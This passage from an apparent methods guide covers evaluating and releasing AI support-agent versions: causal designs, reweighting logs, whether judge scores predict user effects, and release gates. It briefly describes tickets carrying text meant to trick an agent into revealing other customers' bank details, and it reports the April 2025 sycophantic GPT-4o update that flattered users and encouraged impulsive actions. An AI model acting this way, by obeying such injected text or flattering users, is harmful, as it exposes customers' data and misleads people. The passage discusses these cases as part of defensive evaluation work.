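The method assumes parallel trends, meaning that without the switch, the French rate would also have risen by 12 points. German tickets may be easier or harder than French ones, as long as that gap would have stayed the same. The team can check whether the two countries' rates moved together in earlier months. A close match supports the assumption, but a French courier strike in December would still break it, and more tickets from the same two countries would not fix the problem.

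The estimate also depends on whether France's rate is assumed to rise by the same number of points as Germany's or by the same percentage. Germany's rate rose by 12 points, which is 22% of its November level. If France's rate would have risen by 22% under A, instead of by 12 points, it would have reached about 73%, and the estimated effect of B would be −3 points.

An interrupted time series needs no second group. The team fits a trend to the weeks before the release, extends it, and compares it with what happened afterwards. A common model is:

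rate in week *t* = *a* + *b* × *t* + *c* × *D* + *d* × *D* × (weeks since release)

*D* is 0 before the release and 1 after it. The coefficient *b* is the trend before the release, *c* is the jump at the release and *d* is the change in the trend. If A's resolution rate had been rising by 0.5 percentage points a week and reached 60% in its last week, the trend predicts 60.5% for the next week. If B then resolves 63%, the estimated jump is 2.5 points, whereas subtracting A's last week from B's first would give 3.

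This assumes that the old trend would have continued and that nothing else changed at the time of the release. The holiday season is a poor time to rely on this assumption, unless the team has data from earlier years. Releases made in response to a bad week are hard to judge because some bad weeks are partly bad luck, so the next week tends to be better whatever the team does. Neighbouring weeks also resemble each other, and an analysis that treats them as independent will produce intervals that are too narrow.

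### Reweighting logged runs

Reweighting estimates B's results from A's records alone by giving more weight to runs in which A did what B would be likely to do. Suppose A offers a refund to half the customers with damaged goods and store credit to the rest, choosing at random, while B would offer a refund to 66%. A's refund tickets get a weight of 0.66 / 0.50 = 1.32, and its store-credit tickets get 0.34 / 0.50 = 0.68. If 70% of refund tickets and 50% of store-credit tickets are resolved, B's estimated resolution rate is 63.2%, compared with 60% for A (illustrative figures).

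The estimate is sound only if the team knows how likely each version was to choose each action. A must also have sometimes taken every action that B would take, because weighting cannot recover the result of an action that never occurred. Finally, no unrecorded factor can have influenced both A's choice and the outcome. If A had offered refunds mostly to customers whom a manager had privately flagged as valuable, the 70% would partly reflect the kind of customer who received refunds.

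Uneven weights make the estimate less precise. The effective sample size is the number of equally weighted runs that would be about as informative:

effective sample = (sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights) ≈ *n* / (mean squared weight)

The approximation holds because the weights average about 1. In the example, the mean squared weight is (1.32² + 0.68²) / 2, or about 1.1, so a thousand tickets have an effective sample size of about 910, a small loss.

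An agent makes many choices in a run, and the weight of the whole run is the product of the weights at each step. If the steps are independent, the mean squared weights multiply as well:

| Steps in a run | Mean squared weight of the run (1.1 per step) | Effective sample from 10,000 runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 9,100 |
| 10 | 2.6 | 3,900 |
| 50 | 117 | 85 |
| 100 | 13,800 | Less than 1 |

At 50 steps, the effective sample size is about 1/117 of the number of runs, even though the versions differ only modestly at each step. Nearly all the weight falls on the few runs in which A happened to behave like B throughout.

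*Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (2026) measured such a collapse on 500 recorded courses of medical treatment. Two ways of choosing treatments with a language model had effective sample sizes of 2.1 and 1.9. With the first, one patient's record carried 63% of the total weight. A numerical method fitted to clinicians' own decisions reached only 2.46, so language models were not the only cause.

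The effective sample can also shrink sharply when each run is a single answer. *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026) studied systems that write several answers and keep the one with the highest score. The effective sample fell from 3,973 prompts for a system that writes one answer to about 25 for one that picks the best of 256.

Free text makes things worse because, as Gonuguntla points out, an agent can write an unlimited number of different commands or messages, and the old model would almost never have produced most of the new model's exact wording. The probabilities may also be missing. *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) notes that logs can mix runs from different prompts, settings and agent versions. More elaborate methods add a model that predicts outcomes, which makes the estimate more stable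 but dependent on those predictions.

Reweighting works better for a few short, well-defined choices. *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* (2025) applied it to a coaching agent's choice of tool and style, one turn at a time, and made no claim about the long-run value of a different policy. A refund team could use it to compare two rules for when to offer store credit, if A had chosen between the options partly at random and the software had logged the probability of each option.

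For a new model that writes its own messages, generating new answers is usually simpler than reweighting another model's answers. According to *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025), generating text with a candidate model is cheap, while grading it against human judgments or business outcomes is expensive. The refund team can therefore have B answer recorded or invented tickets, though this produces test scores, not resolution rates.

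## When test scores predict effects on users

The refund team would like to release B on its test score alone, because scoring B on test tickets takes hours and an A/B test takes weeks. Schultzberg, who works at Spotify, gives the condition for doing this in the October 2026 paper that supplied the support-agent example. Across comparable past changes, a change's effect on the test score must have predicted its effect on users. The paper calls this trial-level surrogacy. A surrogate is a measurement that stands in for the outcome people care about. A "trial" here is a whole experiment on one change, as in medicine, not a single run of the agent.

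### Four claims about a test

People who call a test "valid" may mean any of four things:

| The test is right about | What it compares | Usual evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Single outputs | One reply with another | A judge and human reviewers give the same verdicts |
| Rankings of models | One model with another | A benchmark ranks models as people's preferences do |
| Individual users | Users within one experiment | The score and the outcome, measured for the same users |
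| Changes | One change to the product with another | Effects of many past changes on both the test and users |

Most validation work covers single outputs or rankings of models. A release decision depends on the claim about changes.

Suppose the refund team's judge marks whether each reply is correct under the refund policy, and human reviewers agree with every verdict. The team then looks back at four changes that it tested on customers (illustrative figures):

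| Change to the agent | Effect on test score | Effect on resolution rate |
|---|---|---|
| Looks up the order before replying | +4 points | +1 point |
| Quotes the policy in full | +4 points | −1 point |
| Tells customers when the money will arrive | 0 | +1 point |
| Opens with a longer greeting | 0 | −1 point |

Quoting the policy makes replies more correct, so the judge and the reviewers are both right about it. But customers find the text confusing and write in again. Across the four changes, test scores don't predict whether customers will benefit, and a more accurate judge would not change that.

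Evidence about individual users can fail in the same way. Schultzberg proves this with an invented set of changes, each of which affects the outcome only through a score measured on the same user, as the usual condition for a surrogate requires. Half the changes raise the score by one unit and half by two, but a separate coin toss decides whether the rise helps or harms users. The score fully explains the effect within every experiment, yet the size of a new change's score gain doesn't predict whether the change will help or harm users. A test can also predict the effects of changes perfectly when the condition on individual users fails.

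In offline testing, a team usually can't check whether scores predict effects on users, because no customer receives the replies being scored. *Criterion Validity of LLM-as-Judge for Business Outcomes in Conversational Commerce* (2026) could compare scores with outcomes because it used real sales conversations. In a pilot of 14 conversations, the judge's overall score correlated weakly with the stage the customer reached (0.355, p = 0.213). Human sellers made all the sales in the pilot and AI agents made none, so the pilot can't separate the effect of a conversation's quality from the effect of who conducted it. Even a strong correlation across conversations wouldn't show that a change that raises an agent's score also improves outcomes, which is what a team needs to know when deciding whether to release the change.

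Schultzberg takes the distinction from clinical research. A blood marker may correlate with survival even when drugs that improve the marker don't help patients live longer. In 1989, Ross Prentice set out a condition for using a marker in place of survival, based on data from individual patients. Michael Daniels and Michael Hughes in 1997, and Marc Buyse and colleagues in 2000, compared whole trials to study whether a treatment's effect on a marker predicts its effect on survival.

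### Noise in the record of past changes

To learn the relationship, a team needs a log of past changes that it both scored on the test and tried on users. The log contains estimates of the two effects, each with sampling error:

observed effect on the test = true effect on the test + error

observed effect on users = true effect on users + error

The errors make the relationship look weaker than it is. Schultzberg works through a hypothetical support agent with 200 past changes, measuring all effects in percentage points:

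| | Effect on test score | Effect on resolution rate |
|---|---|---|
| Average over past changes | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| Variance of the true effects | 4 | 0.09 |
| Variance of the measurement error | 1 | 0.09 |
| Variance that the team observes | 5 | 0.18 |
| Reliability (true variance / observed variance) | 0.8 | 0.5 |

*R*² is the share of the variation in user effects that a straight-line prediction from test effects accounts for. In this case its true value is 0.6. A team that calculates it directly from the log will tend towards:

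observed *R*² = 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.24

Statisticians call this shrinkage "attenuation". Here, noise has made the observed figure 60% lower than the true one, so a team that saw 0.24 might abandon a useful test.

The correction subtracts the known error variances from the observed variances. The covariance, which measures how far the two effects rise and fall together, needs no adjustment as long as the two errors are unrelated. Dividing the squared covariance, 0.216, by the product of the variances gives a squared correlation of 0.216 / (5 × 0.18) = 0.24 with the observed variances and 0.216 / (4 × 0.09) = 0.6 with the true ones.

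The corrected figure is still rough with a log of realistic size. Schultzberg simulated logs of 200 changes in which the errors varied as much as the true effects and the true *R*² was 0.5. The uncorrected estimates averaged about 0.13 and the corrected ones about 0.53, but an individual corrected estimate was typically off by about 0.17.

### Ship, test or kill

Removing the noise from the log is only half the job, because the team will also measure the next change with error. If the new change gains *x* points on the test, and both effects follow normal distributions, the best prediction of its effect on users is:

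average user effect + (covariance / observed test variance) × (*x* − average test effect)

With the figures above, the predicted effect is 0.05 + 0.093 × (*x* − 0.5). True effects scatter around the prediction with a standard deviation of √(0.09 − 0.216/5), or about 0.22 points. From these two numbers, the team can calculate the chance that the change helps users. Under the rule, the team ships the change if that chance is at least 90%, drops it if the chance is at most 10%, and otherwise runs an A/B test.

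| Change in test score | Predicted effect on resolution | Chance that it does not help | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 points | −0.37 points | 96% | Kill |
| 0 | 0.00 | 49% | A/B test |
| +2 points | +0.19 points | 19% | A/B test |
| +2.94 points | +0.28 points | 10% | Ship (the boundary) |
| +4 points | +0.38 points | 4% | Ship |

The lower boundary is −3.02 points. Only 14% of changes score high enough to ship and 6% low enough to kill, so four in five still need an A/B test, even though test scores account for 60% of the variation in user effects. But only about 5% of the changes shipped under the rule would fail to help users, compared with about 43% of all these hypothetical changes.

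The boundaries move a good deal with the strength of the relationship and the risk that the team accepts:

| True *R*² | Tolerated risk | Ship above | Shipped | Killed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 10% | +4.84 points | 2.6% | 0.4% |
| 0.6 | 5% | +3.79 points | 7% | 2.5% |
| 0.6 | 10% | +2.94 points | 14% | 6% |
| 0.6 | 20% | +1.92 points | 26% | 13% |
| 0.9 | 10% | +1.85 points | 27% | 16% |

A more precise test also lowers the boundary. In the middle row, the boundary falls to +2.36 if the test's standard error is half a point instead of one, and rises to +5.18 if the standard error is two points.

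The tolerated risk concerns only the direction of one effect. Under the rule, lowering resolution by 0.01 points is the same mistake as lowering it by five points. The refund team would also need a separate rule for payments to find out whether a version that resolves more tickets makes more wrong payments.

### Which past changes count

The calculation assumes that the next change comes from the same population as the changes in the log. Schultzberg considers this the strongest assumption in the paper. A team that has logged 200 prompt edits can't assume that the relationship between test scores and effects on users will hold when it replaces the model.

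Mixing kinds of change can even create a relationship from nothing. Suppose that within each of two classes the test effect and the user effect are unrelated, and both have a variance of 1. In one class both effects average −3 and in the other both average +3. The pooled data form two clouds, one low on both measures and one high on both, and a line through them fits well:

pooled *R*² = 9² / (10 × 10) = 0.81

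The line only separates the two classes. The team has to distinguish good changes from bad ones within a class, and the line can't be used for that. People make an extreme form of the same mistake when they compare very different models on a benchmark and apply the result to small product changes.

In a less artificial simulation, test scores predicted effects on users with an *R*² of 0.72 for prompt edits, 0.02 for model swaps and 0.27 when the classes were pooled. When Schultzberg applied the pooled rule to the model swaps with a tolerated risk of 5%, it selected about a tenth of them to ship, and 10.6% of those did not help users. A rule built from model swaps alone assigned all of them to an A/B test. Teams should therefore define their classes of change before they look at the results. They can also check whether the slope relating test scores to user effects differs between classes,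 and whether predictions hold for changes not used to fit the line.

These checks work only for differences that the team knows about. In another simulation, one change in five followed a weaker relationship, and the team could not tell which ones from the log. The estimated *R*² was 0.34, close to the true value of 0.33, but 26% of the shipped changes were mistakes under a rule meant to limit mistakes to 10%.

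Other faults in the log can make a test look too good:

- If the team scores the same conversations that it uses to measure the user outcome, the two errors are related. With an error correlation of 0.5, a true *R*² of 0.6 reads as 0.98.
- If the team ran A/B tests only on changes that had already passed an offline check, the log covers a narrow range of test scores. In one such case the correction removed more noise than the data contained, and a true *R*² of 0.6 read as a perfect 1. A team can repair this if it knows what the old check was.

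If a judge's accuracy differs between versions, a test can show an improvement when the new version is worse, or the reverse. Adding more changes to the log doesn't remove this risk.

The log also needs to be long. Schultzberg simulated rules that were estimated from logs of different lengths and meant to keep the error rate within 5%. The average error rate stayed near 3%, but 20% of the rules built from logs of 100 changes exceeded the limit, as did 13% of those built from 200 changes and 6% of those built from 400. In the worst log, 16.8% of shipped changes were mistakes.

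Few support teams could collect this much evidence. In the running case, each measured user effect has a standard error of 0.3 points. At a resolution rate of about 60%, that precision requires about 53,000 tickets per version, so an experiment comparing two versions takes more than five weeks at 20,000 tickets a week. Two hundred such experiments in a row would take about 20 years. Running several at once or using smaller experiments would shorten this, but smaller experiments would leave more noise to correct. The method therefore suits companies that already run hundreds of A/B tests on similar changes, and those companies can also run another test most easily.

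### How the rule hides its own failures

Once a team adopts the rule, it measures user effects only for the changes it A/B tests. It doesn't measure them for changes it ships based on test scores alone, even though a mistake in one of those changes reaches every customer. If large test gains stop helping customers, the A/B tests of changes with mid-range scores may not reveal it.

The relationship between test scores and effects on users could break because people, or automatic methods for improving prompts, learn what the judge rewards. Schultzberg simulated a break in which the relationship held up to a true gain of two points on the test, and further gains made things worse for users. The rule selected about 19 of 150 changes to ship in each period. After the break, 31% of the shipped changes, about six per period, failed to help users, although the rule was supposed to keep that share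 to at most 10%. Monitoring the remaining A/B tests detected the break in only 1.7% of simulations.

A team can recover the missing evidence with audit experiments, which are A/B tests on a random share of the changes it would otherwise ship on their scores. Each change can still go live immediately, while some users stay on the old version for comparison. As with reviews of live tickets, the sample must be random to represent the rest. In the running case, audited changes should raise resolution by 0.38 points on average, so a persistent shortfall is a warning.

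When the simulated team audited 40% of its releases, it detected the break in 96% of simulations, typically after 3.5 periods. It then went back to testing everything, which was the right response because no rule based on test scores alone could have kept the error rate below 21% after the break. Over the rest of the simulation, audits cut the number of harmful releases from 59 to 23.

Those 3.5 periods contain roughly 27 audits. If the refund team considered 50 changes a year and shipped seven of them based on their test scores, it would need nearly four years to complete 27 audits, even if it audited all seven each year. Schultzberg does not determine the best audit rate, but notes that a rule that lets few changes ship saves little in the first place.

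### Headlines at Upworthy

Schultzberg tried the whole method on public data from Upworthy, a news site that randomly showed readers different headlines for the same article and counted clicks. He removed tests with faulty randomisation or too few readers and kept one change per test, which left 183 changes. A judge, GPT-4o-mini, rated each headline five times on how clearly it told readers what they would get.

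Test scores hardly predicted clicks. The corrected *R*² was 0.023, and the fitted rule required a score increase of 134 points on a 100-point scale to ship a headline, so every change went to an A/B test. Noise is a poor explanation for the weak relationship, because both measurements were fairly precise and error should have reduced the observed *R*² only to about 68% of its true value. When the headlines were split into ten classes, with nine to 27 changes in each, the highest class estimate was 0.15 and none of the ten relationships was distinguishable from zero.

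The result is good evidence that the rule blocks releases when it should, but much weaker evidence about agents. Headlines are single lines of text. The judge also gave clearer headlines higher scores, while the site measured clicks, which a headline can attract by withholding the point of the story.

### Versions of a support agent at Nubank

Gupta and colleagues report the opposite result for Nubank's card-delivery agent. They compared ten variants with a baseline and found what they describe as a strong correlation between the fall in the average failure rate on their tests and the rise in customer satisfaction. The two variants that improved most on the tests, by about 20 to 25 points, also had the largest gains in satisfaction. Satisfaction hardly changed with a variant that made little improvement on the tests.

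The judges behind those scores matched the experts' labels only 73% to 89% of the time on four evaluators with published results. This fits Schultzberg's argument that an imperfect judge can still be useful for comparing versions if it is equally accurate on each.

Ten variants are a small sample, however. Gupta and colleagues give no coefficient, but even if it were 0.9, ten independent points would be compatible with a true correlation anywhere from 0.62 to 0.98. The points are also not independent, because later versions kept adding tools and procedures to the same limited baseline, and each point combines the effects of many changes. Adding a tool that replaces lost cards could have a noticeable effect on both test scores and customers. It is harder to determine whether test scores reflect the difference between a slightly better prompt and a slightly worse one, and the plot doesn't isolate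 the effects of such small changes.

Nubank also used the test scores to drop unpromising variants before they reached customers, so the plot can't show whether any of those would have done well.

The relationship also doesn't seem to carry over to Nubank's other agents. The debt-management agent's test failures fell by 3.5 points and its satisfaction score rose by 40. The credit-limit agent's failures fell by about 15 points on one evaluator and 11 on another, but its satisfaction score rose by only 4.5. The evaluators differ, so the numbers are not on one scale. Even so, a company would be unwise to work out how much satisfaction rises per point of test improvement for one agent and apply that figure to another.

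### Engagement with Meta's assistant

The largest body of evidence on a conversational system comes from Li and colleagues. Their layered engagement framework sets out three successive requirements, and meeting a later one can't make up for failing an earlier one. First, the behaviour that a scoring model learns to predict must represent the product outcome. Second, the scoring model must respond to real differences between candidates. Third, the test conversations and the method of combining their scores must preserve the differences that appear in experiments.

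At Meta, the scoring model predicts whether a user will come back within six hours. Each candidate answers 4,832 fixed conversation openings, and the scoring model rates the answers. A formula then predicts the change in engagement from the difference in scores between the candidate and the current version, along with three other facts known before the experiment. One of these is whether the candidate's model belongs to a higher, lower or equal capability tier.

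The main test covers 113 comparisons from eight A/B tests that Meta ran after fixing the formula. The method makes a call when its interval excludes zero, and the call is correct if the A/B test finds a significant effect in the same direction. The F1 score combines the share of calls that are correct with the share of significant effects found:

F1 = 2 × correct calls / (all calls + all significant effects)

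| Comparisons | Method | Calls | Correct | Wrong direction | Significant user effects | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 113 | Raw score | 72 | 24 | 31 | 68 | 34.3% |
| All 113 | Full formula | 75 | 58 | 0 | 68 | 81.1% |
| 35 between tiers | Raw score | 32 | 1 | 31 | 35 | 3.0% |
| 35 between tiers | Full formula | 33 | 33 | 0 | 35 | 97.1% |
| 78 within a tier | Raw score | 40 | 23 | 0 | 33 | 63.0% |
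| 78 within a tier | Full formula | 42 | 25 | 0 | 33 | 66.7% |

Most of the improvement from the raw score to 81.1% comes from comparisons between tiers. In an earlier batch of five experiments, the tier label alone accounted for the corrected direction of every such comparison. The formula succeeded there largely because it used each model's tier, which was known before any testing.

Within a tier, the formula's advantage over the raw score is 3.7 points, ranging from 0 to 11 when whole experiments are resampled. In the earlier batch, which had 68 within-tier comparisons, none of the formula's 12 calls matched a significant effect. Over both batches, 25 of its 54 within-tier calls were correct, or 46%. None pointed in the wrong direction, and some of the other 29 may have been real effects too small for the A/B test to confirm. Li and colleagues mostly use the method to choose between training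 checkpoints and between system prompts, which are usually within-tier comparisons.

The raw score also gives an example of the danger that audits are meant to catch. In Meta's earlier data, it predicted the direction correctly in 57 of 64 comparisons between tiers. In the next batch, it was wrong in all 22. The candidates had gained more on the score than nine-tenths of the earlier ones, but Meta's A/B tests showed that engagement fell in every comparison. A rule that shipped any candidate with a large enough raw gain would have released them.

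Comparisons within one experiment share versions and users, so 113 comparisons from eight experiments provide less information than tests of 113 separate changes would. Li and colleagues computed every prediction before the relevant experiment, but decided how to analyse the results, including the split by tier, after seeing the outcomes. They also caution that engagement is not the same as users' welfare. For a refund agent, higher engagement could mean that users are worse off, since a customer who comes back within six hours may be asking about a refund that never arrived.

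They therefore use the scores to decide which candidates deserve an A/B test, not to approve a launch. Spotify's *Better Experiments with LLM Evals* recommends the same approach. Only about 12% of Spotify's A/B tests end in a positive result that the company ships, so a test that screens out weak ideas can be valuable even if it never replaces an A/B test.

High accuracy at predicting A/B test winners can be misleading. *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026) points out that curated collections of A/B tests contain mostly wins for the new version. A judge that always picked the new version would be right about 75% to 85% of the time but useless for making decisions. The paper's own attempts to predict winners gave mostly negative results, and the one method it did not rule out was inconclusive when tested on new data.

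### What could reconcile these results

The studies disagree less than they appear to, because they scored different things and tested changes of different sizes. Upworthy's judge measured clarity, which is not what made readers click. Nubank built its tests from failures that matter to customers, and Meta trained its scoring model on users' behaviour.

A second study of the Upworthy data supports this explanation. In *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing*, Persson, Schultzberg and Ankargren (2026) used a language model in place of the readers. Its raw responses recovered only 39% of the effect on people, but adjusting them against human outcomes removed the shortfall. A language model can therefore help estimate some effects in the archive, at least on average and when calibrated with human data. The study doesn't show that test scores would predict which individual headline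 changes help.

The size of the difference also matters, and the clearest successes involve large ones, such as a new set of tools at Nubank or a model from another tier at Meta. But teams least need a substitute for an A/B test in these cases, because a small test can detect a large effect. A substitute would save the most time on small changes, which take longer to test. For those, Meta's 46% is the best available figure for a conversational system.

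Some of the missing evidence would take little work to produce. Anyone could rerun the Upworthy analysis with a judge that predicts clicks, since the data and code are public. If *R*² stayed near zero, the mismatch between clarity and clicks would no longer explain the result. Nubank could report each version's effects relative to the previous version, with standard errors, and include the variants it dropped. Meta could publish a noise-corrected *R*² for changes within a tier, using one comparison per experiment, although its 27 experiments are far fewer than the few hundred changes needed in Schultzberg's simulations.

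## Weighing the evidence in a release decision

Releasing a change on its test score alone requires a long log of past experiments, which few companies have. Most teams have a mixture of partial results and may be tempted to average them into one number.

Averaging test scores can obscure the most important result. *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (Maiorano, 2026) describes repeated tests of a marketing assistant. In one run, the assistant completed 100% of its tasks, kept the context of every multi-turn research conversation and passed 97% of its safety tests, but cited evidence in only 50% of the cases that required it. The four figures average 87%, but the build failed because Maiorano's release rule applies a separate threshold to each one.

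*Beyond Object Validation* (Liu, 2026) states the principle as a formula that accepts a release only if every mandatory check passes and the quality score reaches its threshold, so a high score can't make up for a failed check. Liu also reports on a release in which every file passed its own checks, but the report announced 100 points while the ledger supported 60 points and a failed certificate. Someone therefore has to check the release documents against the results.

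It helps to write down the claims on which a release rests and match the evidence to each:

| Claim | Evidence that can support it | Evidence that can only count against it | What has no bearing on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The known fault is fixed | Cut-point replay of the incident through the new code, or repeated live trials if the model caused the fault | Service records, where a recurrence disproves the fix but a quiet week proves little | The overall test score |
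| The agent can do the task | Live trials with an independent check of the outcome | Full replay, where a crash is a bad sign but a pass doesn't involve the new model | The old version's record in service |
| Forbidden actions are rare | A large random sample of verified runs, or a control that makes the action impossible | A small test suite or a short canary release | Customer satisfaction |
| Users are better off | An A/B test, or test scores that have predicted the effects of similar changes | Testers' reports of odd or harmful behaviour | The new version's resolution rate with nothing to compare it to |

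Some tests provide strong evidence against release if the agent fails, but only weak evidence for release if it passes. If B makes one forbidden payment in 50 trials, the team knows that B can make them, but if it makes none, its true rate on such tasks could still be as high as 6%.

Not every release needs all four claims. If B's only advantage is that it costs less to run, the team needs to show that users are not much worse off. It should decide beforehand how large a loss it would accept, say one percentage point in resolution rate, and check that the A/B test's confidence interval excludes anything worse. Finding no statistically significant difference isn't enough, because a small test can miss a large loss.

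### How severity, reversibility and exposure set the standard

Suppose that releasing a good version gains *G* compared with keeping the old one, and releasing a bad version loses *L*. If *p* is the probability that the version is good, releasing it has the better expected result when *pG* is greater than (1 − *p*)*L*, which means:

*p* > *L* / (*L* + *G*)

Suppose a good B would save $2,000 a week for the 25 weeks until its replacement, and a bad B would lose the same amount each week.

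| Illustrative case | Loss if B is bad | Gain if B is good | Release if B is good with a probability above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody notices that B is bad | $50,000 | $50,000 | 50% |
| The team notices and returns to A after two weeks | $4,000 | $50,000 | 7% |
| A bad B also leaks bank details, which costs $5 million | About $5 million | $50,000 | 99% |

Being able to switch back reduces the evidence needed for release because it limits how long losses can last. This helps only if someone notices the problem and switching back repairs most of the damage. Switching back to A stops further bad refunds, but it can't make leaked bank details secret again.

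Limiting exposure to B also reduces the possible loss. If only 5% of customers get B, a bad version loses $200 in two weeks instead of $4,000, and the team can apply what it learns to everyone. Evidence that is too weak for a full release may therefore be enough for a small first stage. But a small share of users can still be a lot of people. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. At that scale, a fault that harmed one user in 100,000 would harm 5,000 people in a week after a full release, and about 50 in a trial on 1% of users.

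By the same formula, requiring a 90% chance of a benefit before release, as one version of Schultzberg's rule does, makes sense if the loss from a bad release is about nine times the gain from a good one.

Teams will rarely know these quantities well. The calculation also sets the company's gains against its customers' losses, as if one could make up for the other. For some harms, the team should instead set a limit that applies however large the gain.

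### Why an A/B test is wrong for a grave, rare harm

Suppose A sends a customer's bank details to a stranger in one ticket in a million, and the team wants to know whether B doubles that rate. An A/B test would need 23.5 million tickets per version, or about 45 years at 20,000 tickets a week, and it would expose more customers to leaks if B did double the rate. A test of ordinary length would probably record no leaks under either version, and someone might report this as "no difference in safety".

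The team can learn more by provoking the harm in a sandbox. The overall rate is the product of two numbers:

rate of harm = how often the dangerous situation arises × how often the agent fails in it

Service records can help estimate how often a risky situation arises, and live trials can help estimate how often the agent fails in it. Suppose one ticket in 10,000 contains text designed to trick the agent into revealing another customer's details. If the agent resists all of 3,000 varied attempts in the sandbox, its failure rate on such attempts is probably below 0.1%, so the overall rate is probably below one in ten million tickets. To support the same bound using normal traffic, the agent would have to handle 30 million tickets without such a failure.

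An attacker who finds a trick the team didn't try will use it in far more than one in 10,000 tickets, so both numbers can change quickly.

A control outside the model is better still. If the agent has no access to other customers' bank details, it can't reveal them, whatever anyone writes to it. The team then has to show that the access rule works, which ordinary software tests do well. An A/B test is still useful for common outcomes, such as whether the new rule makes more customers write in again.

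### Releasing without an experiment

Some teams can't run an experiment that would settle the question. A small company may need most of a year to detect even a two-point gain in resolution. Sometimes the old version will soon be unavailable. Song lists retired models among the changes that come from outside a team, and once a provider retires A's model, the company can't keep A. If companies released only on experimental evidence, many would have to keep a worse agent or switch the service off.

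Relying on service records can lead to badly wrong conclusions, as in the December example, where resolution rose by ten points although B was worse. Also, a team that can choose whether to compare months, countries or trends after seeing the data will probably find a comparison that favours B.

Observational evidence can justify a release without establishing that users are better off. It is most persuasive when the effect is much larger than normal variation and the team knows why the change should have caused it. If a refund tool failed on every payment to one bank and works on every payment after a repair, the team does not need a control group. A three-point rise in the overall resolution rate over a month does not justify a release if the rate often moves by four points in that time.

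The team should choose the comparison before the release, keep the old version ready if it can, and record that it released B without causal evidence of a benefit. Without that record, someone may later cite the release itself as proof that B was better. These steps are not enough if a mistake would be severe and permanent.

### Which version the evidence is about

Test results apply only to the version of the code that was tested. *Loop Engineering* (Pang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how MewDesign, which sells an AI design product, applies this rule to its coding agents. Each approval records who gave it and the action, environment and exact code version it covers. Approval to put a version on the test system doesn't extend to the live one. If anyone adds a commit (a saved change to the code), both the approval and the test results lapse.

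In one case, a review led to a new commit after the earlier version had passed its tests. When an agent examined the new commit about an hour later, the only available results were still for the earlier version, so it stopped instead of reusing them. This shows that the rule worked once. Pang and colleagues built the product they studied and had no comparison group, so they make no claim about how often the rule prevents bad releases.

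A version of an agent includes more than its code. Song recommends a release manifest, a list of the exact prompts, model, tool definitions, rules and scoring criteria that a team deploys together and would roll back together. If a provider replaces the model, the team writes a new manifest and tests again. Creadore also records who made each decision as a version moves from candidate to active service.

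Throwing away every result after every change is the safest rule, and for tests that take seconds it costs almost nothing. For an A/B test that takes a month, a team that edits its prompt every week would never finish one. It helps to know which results a change affects:

| Change after testing | Results it voids | Results that may still hold |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt wording | Simulations, live trials, shadow runs and A/B tests | Replays that take the model's requests from the record |
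| Refund tool code | Cut-point replays of the tool, live trials and A/B tests | Simulated replies that didn't use the tool |
| Model, even under the same name | Every result that involved the model's own output | Tests of the tools and spending limits |
| Judge's scoring criteria | All scores from that judge, for both versions | Ledger checks |
| Refund policy | Any verdict that depended on the old policy | Checks that payments reached the right account |

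To use such a table, the team has to know how the parts interact, and it may be wrong about that. A practical compromise is to freeze B during an A/B test, save up the edits and test them together as the next candidate. An urgent safety repair can't wait, but it should end the test.

### What published release rules have shown

Several recent papers set out rules for deciding what a result can support. Zhu and Chang (2026), in *ClaimReceipt*, present software that marks each claim about an experiment as "pass", "invalid" or "inconclusive". The table compares it with the other published procedures:

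| Procedure | Rule | Trial so far |
|---|---|---|
| Maiorano's gate | Promote a build if five measures all reach their thresholds, roll it back if any misses badly, otherwise hold it | 38 test runs of one assistant before any external launch |
| ClaimReceipt, by Zhu and Chang | Refuse a verdict when the records can't support one | 1,392 old records from simulated sales, and 30 new runs |
| Song's method | Require every trial of every safety case to pass, set a lower bar for quality, then confirm simulated gains in a canary release | A small program with no language model, and an invented example |
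| Loop Engineering, by Pang and colleagues | Count approvals and results only for the exact version | Five changes, of which three reached a test release and two stopped |

None of these trials measured whether users fared better because of the procedure.

Maiorano's gate promoted 36 of the 38 runs, rolled back two and held none. It rolls back a build when a measure falls below 70% of its threshold. The two rollbacks were the first two runs, when evidence coverage was 50% and the rollback line was 56%. Without the coverage measure, the gate would have promoted both. But the analysis counts only those two builds as severe failures, so it can't reveal a fault that all five measures missed. A language-model judge found content problems that the gate had not caught.

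A refund agent would need different thresholds. Under this rule, the rollback threshold for safety is a 66.5% pass rate, so a build that failed a third of its safety tests would be held for human review rather than rolled back.

ClaimReceipt is more useful when the estimate looks good but the evidence is weak. In one simulated sales experiment, a guardrail had an estimated effect of +37.6, with a 95% interval from −34.2 to +109.3, and ClaimReceipt returned "inconclusive". In another, the two arms used different offer formats, so ClaimReceipt marked the comparison as invalid. It can still accept a descriptive claim about what happened while blocking a causal claim about a policy.

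The software also checks for missing runs. Zhu and Chang listed 30 runs before starting them, then withheld the final record of one, and the verdict on completeness changed from "pass" to "inconclusive". This check would help if a team were tempted to leave out a bad trial. The software matched all five verdicts that people had reached on the old records. Zhu and Chang treat this as evidence that it applies the rules faithfully, not that the rules are right.

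An inconclusive verdict doesn't settle what the team should do, so the team needs a default. Song counts an inconclusive verdict as a failure for safety rules. For quality rules, the team leaves it out of the score and reports it separately.

Song's invented example shows why the two kinds of rule need different treatment. A prompt edit raises the overall pass rate of an agent that approves product reviews from 91% to 93.5%, but the agent now publishes personal data in three of 20 relevant cases, so the rule blocks the edit. Song also limits needless refusals, since an agent could otherwise pass every safety test by sending everything to a human.

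Even a perfect score on those 20 cases, with five trials each, would be only modest evidence that such breaches are rare.

### OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The update made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an unusually full account of the evidence the company had before the release.

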